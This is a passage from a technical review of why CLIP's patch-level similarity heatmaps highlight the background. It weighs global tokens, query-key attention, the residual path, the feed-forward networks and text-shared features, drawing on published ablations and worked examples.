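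### Can a few tokens invert a whole map?

The score contrast, mSC, averages over every patch in a region, which limits the effect of a few bright ones. If 2% of the patches in a 14 by 14 grid are global tokens, there are about four. Suppose a dog covers 50 patches, the background covers the other 146, and all four global tokens are in the background with the highest possible value of 1. They contribute 4/146 to the background average, or 2.7 percentage points. Ten such tokens would contribute 6.8 points. The mSC of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lies between -17% and -23%, so even ten global tokens, all in the background at the maximum value, would account for less than half of the contrast.

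Larger models do not seem to have more of these patches. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, found only two or three natural outliers per image in CLIP's ViT-L/14, which has 256 patches. When they masked these, other patches became outliers, so more patches can act as global tokens than do at any one time. But only the active ones could brighten an ordinary heatmap in this way.

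Very bright tokens can hide part of the inversion because they stretch the colour scale. Removing them would then make the map look more inverted, even though no other patch's value had changed.

For a larger effect, global tokens would have to pass their content on to other background patches. Suppose that attention adds an amount $a_p$ of some shared content $g$ to each patch vector $x_p$. Before normalisation, the patch's match with the text vector $t$ is then

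$$(x_p + a_p\,g)\cdot t = x_p\cdot t + a_p\,(g\cdot t).$$

If every patch takes in the same amount of whole-image information, all the matches shift equally and their order stays the same. Assuming that $g$ matches the text, spreading favours the background only if background patches take in more than object patches do. The DeCLIP measurements average over all ordinary patches, so they show that this information can spread but not that background patches receive more of it.

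### Background bias without global tokens

The direct test would be to move the tokens out of the image and measure mSC before and after, but there seem to be no published results of this kind. Such a test should also report the cosines before rescaling, because removing a few bright patches can change mSC by itself.

The closest test comes from Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*. They compared each patch with the vector for the whole image instead of with a text, using ImageNet photographs that had a single marked object. Then they counted how often the most similar patch was inside the object's box:

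| Training | Transformer | Transformer with registers | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 42.7% | 41.5% | 68.4% |
| Image-text pairs (OpenCLIP) | 39.8% | 37.6% | 53.9% |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens, but the most similar patch fell on the object slightly less often than before. Shi and colleagues conclude that high-norm tokens are not the root cause of the inversion, and propose that information about the object spreads into background patches much more widely.

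In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, they could also delete more than half of the image without reducing accuracy if they started with the patches most similar to the CLS token. Accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted the least similar patches first. The misleading similarity therefore extends over a large part of the image, not just a handful of patches.

The background bias was also present from the start of training, whereas the outliers in DINOv2 appeared only a third of the way through. These are different models, so the comparison of timing is only suggestive. When Shi and colleagues limited attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the most similar patch was on the object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%. This fits the idea that long-range attention spreads the object's information. But classification accuracy also fell, from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the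 networks differed in more than where information spread.

However, similarity to the CLS token is not a reliable substitute for similarity to a text. Shi and colleagues' measure shows a background bias even in an ordinary image classifier, whereas in Schaffer and colleagues' tests, the patch maps of such classifiers almost always favoured the object. The test with registers therefore makes global tokens less likely to be the main cause of inverted text heatmaps, but does not rule them out.

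CLIP's ResNets give another reason to doubt this explanation. Their maps are inverted about as strongly, yet their patches do not attend to one another before the final pooling layer, and they lack the transformer feed-forward networks in which Jiang and colleagues found register neurons.

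## Does query-key attention connect patches to the wrong regions?

The last layer of both CLIP's ResNets and its vision transformers has an attention step with learned queries, keys and values. In a 2023 paper, Li and colleagues attributed the inverted maps to this step. Queries and keys come from different learned matrices, and nothing in CLIP's training forces them to link patches of the same object. A patch on a dog may therefore attend mostly to the grass around it and take on information from the grass.

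Later work supports part of this claim. Object patches in the last layer spread much of their attention beyond the object, and replacing that attention corrects the maps. But separate query and key matrices work much better in earlier layers. In the transformers, the patch vectors also already favour the background before the last attention step.

### Two ways to mix three patches

If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, the original attention and Li and colleagues' replacement compute

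$$O_{qk} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad O_{vv} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{VV^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The replacement, value-value attention, compares tokens by their value vectors, so each token attends to tokens like itself. It needs no new training.

Suppose a picture has two dog patches, each with the value (2, 0), and one grass patch with the value (0, 2), where the first number represents dog content and the second grass content. In value-value attention, a dog patch's scores with the three patches are the inner products of their values, divided here by 2 to keep the numbers simple. The scores are 2, 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The dog patch's output is about (1.87, 0.13), so it still contains mostly dog content.

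The query-key scores depend on two other matrices and could follow many patterns. Two of them are shown here beside value-value attention:

| Attention | Output at a dog patch | Output at the grass patch |
|---|---|---|
| Value-value | (1.87, 0.13) | (0.43, 1.57) |
| Query-key, each region attends to the other | (0.43, 1.57) | (1.87, 0.13) |
| Query-key, every patch attends to the grass | (0.43, 1.57) | (0.43, 1.57) |

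If the first number determines how well a patch matches "a dog", the second pattern inverts the map. The third pattern mixes just as much grass into the dog patches, but it gives both regions the same output, so it can only flatten the map. An inversion also requires the grass patches to take in more dog content than the dog patches do.

Li and colleagues reason that value-value attention works because a token has the highest cosine similarity with itself, followed by nearby or similar tokens. But the formula uses inner products, which favor long vectors. A patch with the value (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with itself but 3 with a patch whose value is (3, 1). In *Grounding Everything* (2023), Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues therefore scaled the vectors to length 1 and adjusted the softmax temperature to match. Together, these changes raised value-value attention's segmentation score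 on VOC from 41.9% to 44.4% mIoU.

### How much attention falls on the object

Li and colleagues' first piece of evidence is a measure they call mFSR, the share of attention that falls on the named object. With $A_p$ for the last layer's attention to patch $p$, averaged over the heads, and $G_p$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, it is

$$\mathrm{mFSR} = \operatorname{mean}_{c}\,\operatorname{mean}_{s}\left(\frac{\sum_p A_p G_p}{\sum_p A_p}\right),$$

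averaged over images $s$ and then over classes $c$. They plotted the share of samples that exceeded each of a range of thresholds. Most samples passed with value-value attention, but few did with query-key attention.

The weakness is in the choice of $A$, which is the attention of the single patch with the highest score on the similarity map. In an inverted map, that patch is often in the background. With ViT-B/16, Liu and colleagues found it inside the object's box in only about a fifth of cases. Even if attention never left the region where it started, it would put 100% of its weight on the object when it started there and 0% when it started in the background, so its average would be at most about 20%. The low mFSR of query-key attention could thus partly result from the inversion it is meant to explain.

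Li and colleagues don't say whether both kinds of attention started from the same patch. If each started from the brightest patch of its own map, value-value attention had an advantage because it usually started on the object. If both started from the same background patch, a high mFSR would mean value-value attention linked the lawn to the dog, which is the opposite of what it should do.

A fairer test starts from every patch on the object, regardless of its score. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on VOC in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, using the annotated outlines. In ViT-B/16, value-value attention stayed largely on the right class, while query-key attention spread well beyond it. This supports Li and colleagues' description without relying on the inverted map. But it doesn't show that query-key attention is biased toward the background,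 because uniform attention would also put 80% of its weight outside an object that fills a fifth of the picture.

### Changing the attention

The stronger evidence is an ablation on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, in which Li and colleagues changed the attention and measured the score contrast, mSC:

| Change | mSC |
|---|---|
| None | -16.73 |
| Value-value attention in the last layer | +29.13 |
| Value-value attention in several layers, in place | -7.73 |
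| Value-value attention in several layers, on a parallel path | +32.30 |
| The same parallel path without feed-forward networks | +34.32 |

Changing only the last layer moves the average from clearly inverted to clearly correct, so the patch vectors entering that layer must contain enough information to locate the object.

Changing several layers in place does much worse. Each modified layer passes unfamiliar vectors to the next one, which learned its weights for the original vectors. Li and colleagues avoided this by leaving the original path intact. From the seventh block on, value-value attention takes its input $x_i$ from the original path and adds its output to a separate sum:

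$$\hat{x}_{i+1} = \begin{cases} f_{vv}(x_i) + x_i & \text{at the first modified block,}\\ f_{vv}(x_i) + \hat{x}_i & \text{after it.}\end{cases}$$

The heatmap comes from $\hat{x}$, while CLIP's score still comes from the original path. This adds only about three points to the result for the last layer alone. The starting block also has little effect, as moving it anywhere between 1 and 10 changed mSC on COCO by 0.42 points.

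The ablation may not fully isolate the effect of attention. Its last row matches the score of the full CLIP Surgery method, which also subtracts what the maps for different texts have in common. The modified architecture scored +31.15 without the subtraction, so the other modified rows probably include it too. The subtraction adds about three points to the modified architecture's score, far less than the 46-point change from the original map to the modified last layer, but Li and colleagues didn't test it with the original attention.

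### The choice of matrix hardly matters

According to Li and colleagues, the attention weights should come from the same matrix as the values. Bousselham and colleagues tested this by comparing queries with queries and keys with keys. On VOC, the original attention scored 10.4% mIoU, value-value attention 41.9%, query-query 43.8% and key-key 43.9%. The pattern was the same on PASCAL Context. The weights evidently don't need to come from the value matrix, as long as the same matrix produces both sides of the comparison.

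Bousselham and colleagues explain this as clustering. Each token moves toward the average of the tokens that resemble it, so patches of the same object become more alike. In a simulation with 20 random vectors, repeating the step produced fewer, larger clusters.

The matrix doesn't even have to be a trained one. Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023), in *SCLIP*, added query-query and key-key attention together in the last layer and raised the score on VOC, with a background class included, from 18.8% to 59.1%. They then replaced the trained matrices:

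| Matrix used to compare tokens | VOC, mIoU |
|---|---|
| Trained query and key matrices (SCLIP) | 59.1% |
| Identity (no projection) | 57.5% |
| One random matrix | 57.1% |
| Matrix trained on 64 annotated images | 60.4% |

A random matrix $W$ with independent entries works because $WW^{\top}$ is close to a multiple of the identity. $XWW^{\top}X^{\top}$ is then close to a multiple of $XX^{\top}$, which compares the tokens directly. The similarities between the patch vectors entering the last layer are already roughly right, and almost any direct comparison of the vectors can recover them.

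### Why the last layer is different

*ResCLIP* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that in CLIP's middle layers, a patch on a cat attended to other parts of the cat to some extent, whereas in the last layer the attention looked much the same from every starting patch. Every layer has separate query and key matrices trained without patch-level supervision, so these features alone aren't enough to link patches to the wrong regions. ResCLIP's full method mixes the average attention of middle layers into SCLIP's last layer and also adjusts the attention with an initial segmentation map. It raised the score on VOC without a background class from 80.4% to 84.6%, but the mixing may account for only part of that gain.

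Wang and colleagues also used single attention maps from earlier layers in the last layer. Maps from layers 1, 3 and 5 raised the score on VOC from 18.8% to between 41.5% and 43.0%, while the map from layer 7 reached only 21.9%. The early layers attend to small areas, so much of the gain may come simply from keeping attention close to the starting patch. Limiting the last layer's own attention to a window of 3 by 3 patches gave 42.9%.

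The difference may be partly due to CLIP's architecture. In the last block, the score uses only the CLS token's query, so training never adjusts the query matrix according to what the patch queries do there. In earlier blocks, attention between patches still affects the score through later blocks. This can't explain the whole decline, because the attention map from layer 7 was already poor, and the DeCLIP measurements showed attention gathering on a few global tokens by layer 9.

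### Similar attention everywhere

Wang and colleagues describe CLIP's patch features as "spatial-invariant", meaning they tend to stay the same wherever the patch is. In their pictures, the last layer's attention outlined the main objects but looked very similar from different starting patches. They argue this suits a model trained to represent the whole image with one vector.

Wang and colleagues' other main observation is a segmentation map of a flamingo in water. CLIP chose the right labels from ten options but put "water" on the flamingo and "flamingo" on the water and land. They took this as a sign that CLIP recognises the objects and then misplaces them, and suspected that attention was the cause because it moves information between positions.

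Similar attention cannot by itself produce such a swap. If all patches attended in the same way, the attention step would add the same vector to each, as in the third row of the dog-and-grass example. Any difference between the flamingo and the water would then have to come from the vectors the patches already had.

### Diffuse and concentrated at once

*Exploring CLIP's Dense Knowledge for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) calls query-key attention "overly uniform", and *DiCLIP* (2026) describes it as overly smooth. These descriptions seem to conflict with the finding that patches send about half their attention to ten global tokens.

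Zohra and colleagues tested whether the spread itself does harm. Softmax gives every patch some weight, however irrelevant it is. They replaced it in the last layer with a function called α-entmax, which turns a score $z_j$ into the weight

$$p_j = \big[(\alpha-1)z_j-\tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ depends on the scores and makes the weights sum to 1. Any patch below it gets a weight of exactly zero. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the function becomes softmax, and Zohra and colleagues mostly used 1.2. The mIoU values on VOC, in percent, were:

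| Attention | ViT-B/16, softmax | ViT-B/16, sparse | ViT-L/14, softmax | ViT-L/14, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 13.35 | 23.25 | 6.48 | 12.64 |
| Query-query | 33.21 | 42.58 | 6.11 | 17.52 |
| Key-key | 21.33 | 30.08 | 5.02 | 9.69 |
| Value-value | 45.27 | 42.52 | 24.55 | 30.92 |

Sparse attention helped in every case except value-value attention on ViT-B/16, which already stayed on the right class and so had little to remove. Dropping the same number of patches at random had no effect. In some example heatmaps, a sheep, a cow and a horse also changed from mostly blue to mostly red, but Zohra and colleagues don't report contrast scores.

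They conclude that the gain is proportional to how diffuse the attention was. Their other results fit this less well. On the ADE20K dataset, ViT-B/16 gained only 0.4 points with query-key attention but 7.2 points with query-query attention, even though query-query attention is more focused on the object.

Zohra and colleagues use "diffuse" to mean that an object patch gives much of its attention to patches outside its class, whether or not that attention is spread evenly. Suppose a dog patch gives 51% of its attention to ten global tokens on the lawn. The other 186 patches then share 49%, or about 0.26% each on average. This attention is diffuse in their sense, even though about half of it is concentrated on ten patches.

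Sparse attention would remove much of the tail of small weights but keep the global tokens, whose weights would then grow. This may be why the original attention, even after the change, scores only about half as high as value-value attention. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature until each patch attended only to its highest-weighted token, the score on VOC fell from 18.8% to 14.8%, so the strongest links are often wrong too.

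### Attention against the residual path

Even if replacing the attention pattern corrects the inversion, that doesn't prove the original pattern caused it, because the replacement also changes the length of the attention output. The last block adds this output to each patch's existing vector. Averaging $n$ unrelated value vectors of length $r$ gives an output of length about $r/\sqrt{n}$, while a patch that attends mainly to itself gets an output of length close to $r$. More selective attention therefore has more influence on the sum.

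Lan and colleagues found that the types of attention whose output vectors had larger norms tended to segment better. When they multiplied the attention output by a constant, which enlarges it without changing where any patch attends, the scores improved for all types. SCLIP also benefits from this effect because it adds two sets of attention weights, so each row sums to 2 and the output is roughly twice as large.

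To separate the two effects, one can compare attention types after removing the residual connection. Lan and colleagues did this with ViT-B/16, removing the feed-forward network as well. The average mIoU on five datasets was:

| Attention | Full last block | Attention output only |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 12.6% | 27.6% |
| Query-query | 27.3% | 37.5% |

In the right-hand column, multiplying the output by a constant would not change the scores, because cosine similarity ignores length. Query-query attention still scores 9.9 points higher than query-key attention, so where the patches attend matters. In the full block the advantage is 14.7 points, probably in part because the query-query output outweighs the residual path. But removing the residual connection and feed-forward network helps the original query-key attention about as much as switching to query-query attention does.

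CLIP's ResNets are the clearest case for the claim that untrained query-key links put content in the wrong place. Computing their similarity maps requires a query for each of the 49 positions, but training used only one query, for the average of those positions. Li and colleagues' full method corrects these maps too, although the subtraction step may have contributed. The residual path cannot explain the correction because the ResNets' attention-pooling layer doesn't have one.

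In the transformers, the inversion cannot begin in the last layer's attention. Schaffer and colleagues found that in ViT-B/16 the patch vectors already favour the background in nearly all images before they reach that layer. Value-value attention can still produce a correct map from that input because the value and output matrices transform the vectors before they are compared with the text. Query-key attention in earlier layers may have helped to create the inversion, but the in-place experiment cannot show whether it did, because it also disrupted every later layer.

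## Where in the last layer does the inversion appear?

In the last block of a vision transformer, each patch's final vector is the sum of the vector that enters the block (the residual), the attention output and the output of the feed-forward network. Researchers can draw a separate map from each of the three to see which ones highlight the background.

In OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, the attention output favours the object, even with the original query-key attention. The inversion returns when the block adds the residual, and the feed-forward network hardly changes it. There is no tested explanation yet for why the sum is more strongly inverted than the residual alone.

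### Segmenting with each part alone

Lan and colleagues took the last block of ViT-B/16 apart and used each part to segment COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also has labels for surfaces such as grass and sky:

| Vectors compared with the texts | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Residual plus attention output | 4.4% |
| Residual alone | 0.01% |
| Attention output alone | 11.6% |

Adding the residual to the attention output cuts the score by more than half. Lan and colleagues conclude that the errors in CLIP's segmentation maps come mainly from the residual connection.

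The residual's score of 0.01% is so low that the residual may be giving nearly all patches the same few labels. If every patch in every image got the same label, that class would score its share of the total area and the other 170 COCO-Stuff classes would score zero. For a class that covers 2% of the area, the mean over all 171 classes would be about 0.01%. Such a failure would make the residual useless for segmentation, but it would not show whether its heatmap for a single word is inverted.

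*Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* (2024) supports the result with a similar experiment. Removing the residual connection and the feed-forward network from the last block of ViT-B/16, while keeping query-key attention, raised the score on COCO-Stuff from 5.7% to 16.7% and the average over eight benchmarks from 13.6% to 29.7%. Keeping the whole block and changing only the attention, so that patches attended more to their neighbours and to patches with similar keys, raised the average to 27.9%.

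Lan and colleagues argue that earlier repairs to the attention step worked partly by lengthening its output, so that the residual had less influence. Comparing ViT-L/14 with ViT-B/16 tests this idea, because ViT-L/14 has a much longer residual. SCLIP, which changes the attention but keeps the residual, averaged 23.6% on five datasets with ViT-L/14. Removing the residual and the feed-forward network raised this to 34.7%. With ViT-B/16, the same removal added only about two points to SCLIP's 35.2%.

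In ViT-L/14, comparing queries with queries or keys with keys gave worse results than the original attention when the residual was kept. Improving the attention evidently helps little when the residual, a much longer vector, is added to its output.

### Large values in a few channels

Lan and colleagues attribute the harm to a few channels with very large values. The largest value in CLIP's residual grows with depth, and in the last layer it is nearly 90 times as large as in earlier layers. In DINO, the largest value stays fairly constant.

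Large values in the same channels make vectors point in nearly the same direction. For example, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, but without the first channel their cosine is 0. If all patches share such a channel, they all match a given text about equally well, and small differences determine where the map is bright. This could explain why the residual segments so badly. It does not explain why the background scores higher, because a direction that all patches share equally does not raise one region's score above another's.

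The evidence that all patches share these channels is also incomplete, because a single large value can strongly affect the measure used. Lan and colleagues applied a softmax to all the numbers in a layer's output at once and used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the weight was spread. From the middle layers on, the entropy fell to nearly 0 for the residual but stayed at about 1 for the attention output. With 196 patches and 768 channels, the softmax covers about 150,000 numbers. If all the others were near zero, a single value of 12 would take about half of the weight, because $e^{12}$ is about 163,000.

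One high-norm token could therefore produce a low entropy by itself. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* describes such tokens in CLIP. They have a few very active channels, and their cosine similarities with one another are above 0.98, even across images. The same channels may also be active in ordinary patches, but less strongly.

Removing channels is a more direct test. Lan and colleagues deleted the residual's highest-valued channels, added the rest back to the attention output, and averaged the segmentation scores over eight datasets:

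| Share of residual channels removed | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Top 5% | 30.2% |
| Top 10% | 33.5% |
| Top 30% | 37.4% |
| Top 50% | 38.0% |
| Top 70% | 38.1% |
| All | 38.1% |

The top 5% of channels, about 38 of 768, account for half of the loss. The other half is spread over many more channels, so a few extreme values are only part of the problem. Normalising the residual, which greatly shortens it, also gave 38.1% with every channel kept. The residual's size relative to the attention output therefore seems to matter more than whether particular channels are present.

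A strong residual is harmful in some layers but can help slightly in others. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* tests a stronger residual path in the two blocks before the last one, multiplying the existing vectors by 1.1 and the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network by 0.9. This raised the average score on four datasets from 27.5% to 28.1%. In these blocks, the residual path still carries features from earlier layers, where patches of different classes are easier to tell apart.

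### The sign at each step

Segmentation scores cannot show which part of the block favours the background. Liu and colleagues measured this on COCO by comparing the vectors at each step with the name of an object in the picture. Their measure, the in-out gap, is the mean response inside the object's box minus the mean response outside it. If $f_p$ is the vector for patch $p$ and the response is the cosine with the text vector $t$, the gap for one object is

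$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{mean}_{p\,\in\,\text{box}}\cos(f_p,t)\;-\;\operatorname{mean}_{p\,\notin\,\text{box}}\cos(f_p,t).$$

A negative gap means the map is inverted. The values are much smaller than the mSC values given earlier, probably because mSC first rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. The two measures are not directly comparable.

For each part of the last block, Liu and colleagues report the average gap and the share of objects for which the brightest patch lay inside the box:

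| Vectors compared with the text | ViT-B/16, gap | ViT-B/16, brightest patch in box | ViT-L/14, gap | ViT-L/14, brightest patch in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block input (the residual) | -0.013 | 15.7% | -0.014 | 12.2% |
| Attention output | +0.091 | 48.9% | +0.111 | 55.5% |
| Attention output plus residual | -0.043 | 19.2% | -0.048 | 13.8% |
| Feed-forward output | +0.002 | 26.2% | +0.013 | 26.4% |
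| Final output | -0.042 | 19.9% | -0.048 | 14.0% |
| Contribution to the CLS token | +0.275 | 65.7% | +0.287 | 68.9% |

The vectors that enter the block already favour the background, as Schaffer and colleagues also found. The attention output favours the object, but adding the residual makes the gap negative again. Both networks show this pattern.

This is strong evidence against the claim that query-key attention in the last layer causes the inversion in transformers. Object patches do spread much of their attention beyond the object, and other kinds of attention segment better. But the information object patches gather through attention still matches the object's name better than what background patches gather.

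Liu and colleagues also averaged the patch vectors inside each box and checked whether the average was closest to the right class name. With ViT-B/16, it was for 5.2% of objects with the block input, 35.7% with the attention output, and 15.1% after adding the residual. Adding the residual therefore makes objects harder to recognise as well as to locate.

None of this applies to CLIP's ResNets, whose attention-pooling layer has no residual connection.

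### What each patch gives the CLS token

The last row of the table uses vectors that do affect CLIP's score. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, pointed out that the attention output at the CLS token is a sum with a separate term for each patch and head. Liu and colleagues added up the terms for each patch $i$ over the heads $h$ of one block:

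$$C_i = \sum_h A^{h}_{\text{CLS},i}\;\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\,W^{h}_{v}W^{h}_{o}\,P.$$

Here $A^{h}_{\text{CLS},i}$ is the CLS token's attention weight on the patch, $W^{h}_{v}$ and $W^{h}_{o}$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ is the projection into the joint space. The result is the patch's contribution to the CLS token, which can be compared with a text embedding.

With these contributions, the brightest patch lies inside the box for about two-thirds of objects in both networks, compared with a fifth or less with the final patch vectors.

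Both the contribution and the residual start from the same vector $x_i$. When Liu and colleagues compared that vector directly with the text, the gap was -0.013 for ViT-B/16. After the value and output matrices transformed it for the CLS token, the gap was +0.275. The information about the object is therefore in roughly the right place when it enters the last block, but a direct comparison with the text does not reveal it. The score is computed from the CLS token, so training pushes the last block to put the information it sends there into a form that matches text, but it puts no such pressure on the residual at the patch positions.

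The contributions also favour the object in earlier blocks, although less strongly. Counting back from the last block of ViT-B/16, the gaps are +0.275, +0.215, +0.132 and +0.021.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the CLS token's attention selects the patches that match the text. If the gap is based on cosines, this can be only part of the explanation. Within one head, the attention weight changes the length of a patch's contribution but not its cosine, so the weights can affect the cosine only by changing how much each head counts.

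They also tested the patches' value vectors without any attention weights and found a gap of 0.000 for ViT-B/16. This result is harder to interpret because the value vectors were worse than the final patch vectors at recognising the objects in boxes (8.4% against 11.3%) but much better at segmentation (an average of 26.3% against 11.9%). The two tests may have processed the value vectors differently, for example by leaving out the output matrix in one.

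Gandelsman and colleagues had already used patch contributions, summed over all layers, as heatmaps for OpenCLIP. On ImageNet-Segmentation, their maps reached an mIoU of 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for the best of the six other methods they tested. They also subtracted the average map for all ImageNet class names, which may account for some of the improvement.

### How the sum can be more inverted than its parts

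In ViT-B/16, the residual has a gap of -0.013 and the attention output has a gap of +0.091. One might expect their sum to lie somewhere in between, but it is -0.043. The reason must lie in how cosine similarity treats a sum. For a residual $r$, an attention output $a$ and a text vector $t$,

$$\cos(r+a,\,t)=\frac{\lVert r\rVert\cos(r,t)+\lVert a\rVert\cos(a,t)}{\lVert r+a\rVert}.$$

The denominator can differ from patch to patch. If the lengths were the same in every patch and $r$ and $a$ were always perpendicular, the sum's gap could not fall below -0.013. Unless the two vectors largely cancel, their lengths or angles must differ between the object and the background.

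One possibility, which seems to be untested, is that object patches have longer residuals. Suppose every attention output has length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 with the text on the object and 0.2 on the background. The residuals are perpendicular to both the text and the attention outputs, with a length of 10 on the object and 2 on the background:

| | Object | Background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output alone | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
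| Residual alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | $0.3/\sqrt{1^2+10^2}\approx0.030$ | $0.2/\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx0.089$ | -0.059 |

Adding the residual inverts the map even though the residual contains nothing related to the text. It lengthens every vector without improving the match, and it lengthens the object's vectors much more than the background's. A smaller difference would also invert the map. If the background residual has length 2, an object residual longer than about 3.2 is enough.

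The example could also explain why a stronger attention output corrects the map. If the attention outputs were 100 times as long, the residuals would hardly affect the direction of the sum, and the cosines would return to almost 0.3 and 0.2.

However, high-norm tokens tend to form in plain backgrounds, so some background patches would have longer residuals than patches on the object. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports extremely large values in CLIP's ViT-L, in patches whose position varies from image to image. Such patches are few, so among the remaining patches, those on the object could still have the longer residuals, but no published work seems to have measured residual length on and off the object.

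The calculation also leaves out the final layer normalisation. Gandelsman and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the numbers in $x$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. The normalisation gives some channels more weight than others and adds the same $\beta$ to every patch. A large channel may count for little after this step and the projection, so the lengths in the example would have to be measured as they affect the projected vectors.

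A direct test would set every residual in an image to the average residual length for that image, then measure the gap again. Lan and colleagues tried a similar normalised residual, but it was also much shorter than the original, so its good segmentation score could come from the shorter length alone.

### The feed-forward network

Li and colleagues also blamed the feed-forward networks. They measured the cosine similarity between each module's output at the CLS token and the names of the classes in the picture. The last feed-forward network averaged only 0.1231, well below the average similarity between CLIP's final image vector and the names of absent classes. They concluded that these networks push the image vector toward wrong classes.

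They then built heatmaps from the parallel path described earlier. The mSC on PASCAL Context was -4.28% with only the feed-forward outputs and +34.32% with only the attention outputs. The feed-forward outputs therefore make poor heatmaps, but this doesn't show that they cause the inversion, because the unmodified map is much more inverted and a parallel path with both kinds of output still gave the object much higher scores than the background. In the published formula, the path also starts with the patch vectors that enter the seventh block, so the -4.28% may partly reflect the residual.

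Liu and colleagues measured the gap in the original last block. For ViT-B/16, it is already -0.043 before the feed-forward network and -0.042 after it. They also replaced the feed-forward network's output at every patch with its average over all patches, which keeps what the network adds everywhere and removes what it adds to particular patches. The gap changed only from -0.042 to -0.046 for ViT-B/16 and from -0.048 to -0.050 for ViT-L/14. If the patch-specific part of the output caused the inversion, removing it should have brought the gap closer to zero.

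Removing the feed-forward network can still improve segmentation, depending on what happens to the residual. Lan and colleagues tested all four combinations in ViT-B/16 with query-query attention. The average mIoU on five datasets was:

| | With feed-forward network | Without feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| With residual | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Without residual | 33.7% | 37.5% |

Removing the network makes the result slightly worse when the residual is in place, but adds 3.8 points when the residual is also removed. Lan and colleagues explain that without the residual, the network receives an input very different from what it received in training, so its output is no longer useful.

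The feed-forward networks also contribute little directly to CLIP's score. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced what these networks add to the final CLS vector with its average over ImageNet, OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 67.0% with ViT-B/16 and from 75.3% to 74.1% with ViT-L/14. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) likewise identifies attention as the main source of the match between image and text.

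The experiment by Gandelsman and colleagues leaves out indirect effects, such as a feed-forward network in one block changing what later blocks attend to. The tests of the last block also do not cover the feed-forward networks in earlier blocks. Their outputs are part of the residual that enters the last block, so they may have helped to make it favour the background.

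## Do features shared by all text prompts light up the background?

The patch vectors that enter the last block of CLIP's transformers already favour the background. The prompt's wording may have little to do with this, because a patch of lawn that matches "a dog" well may match almost any text well. Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of a patch's similarity to a text is the same for every text. A heatmap stretches the differences between patches over the whole colour scale, so this shared component can dominate the heatmap even when the text has little influence.

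The shared component exists, and in some images it is brighter on the background. Subtracting it could fix an inverted map. However, Li and colleagues said it caused noisy activations, not inversion, and they reported the subtraction only on maps that a change to the attention step had already corrected.

### The map for an empty string

Li and colleagues attribute the shared component to the number of things CLIP can recognise. They argue that any one class activates only a few of CLIP's features, and that the many others, which they call redundant, still add to the similarity. To isolate these redundant features, they gave the text encoder an empty string, which leaves only the start and end markers. The resulting maps had bright spots in much the same places as maps for real labels on the same photographs.

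On PASCAL Context, they also measured the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) from the maps for real labels to the empty-string map and to a map of zeros. They concluded that CLIP's predictions for different classes depend heavily on redundant features.

A map of zeros is a weak baseline. If map values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, two unrelated maps would differ by about 0.17 per point, while each would differ from zero by 0.5. A fairer test would compare against the empty-string map of a different photograph. The visual resemblance is therefore better evidence than the distances, although it rests on a few examples. Li and colleagues also did not measure whether the empty-string map is brighter on or off the objects, which is what matters for inversion.

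Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, examined both questions only by eye. They used heatmaps to darken the irrelevant parts of a picture before passing it to a larger model. In their CLIP model, a ViT-L, patches from backgrounds and large areas of one colour had much higher similarity to the text than patches showing specific objects. This pattern hardly changed with the text. When a question mentioned only a computer, the inverted map still highlighted a chair and a blanket.

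In a second map, built from each patch's contribution to the CLS token, the highlighting did move from the blanket to the computer when the question changed from one to the other.

These pictures suggest that the shared component itself highlights the background. Yu and colleagues suspect that plain patches store information about the whole image, which would make global tokens one place where the shared component is found. Kang and colleagues similarly found that their maps comparing every word with every patch often looked alike for correct and incorrect sentences, though some resemblance is expected because an incorrect sentence can name the same objects as the correct one.

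### Subtracting what the texts share

Li and colleagues' correction, which they call feature surgery, needs a list of $K$ texts, such as all the class names in a dataset. Let $x_p$ be the vector of patch $p$ and $t_c$ the vector of text $c$, both scaled to length 1, and let $j$ number the channels. The steps are:

1. Multiply the two vectors channel by channel: $F_{p,c,j} = x_{p,j}\,t_{c,j}$. Adding these products over $j$ would give the ordinary cosine.
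2. Compare the CLS vector with every text, multiply the cosines by 2, and apply a softmax. This gives each class a share $s_c$, and its weight is $w_c = s_c/\operatorname{mean}(s)$.
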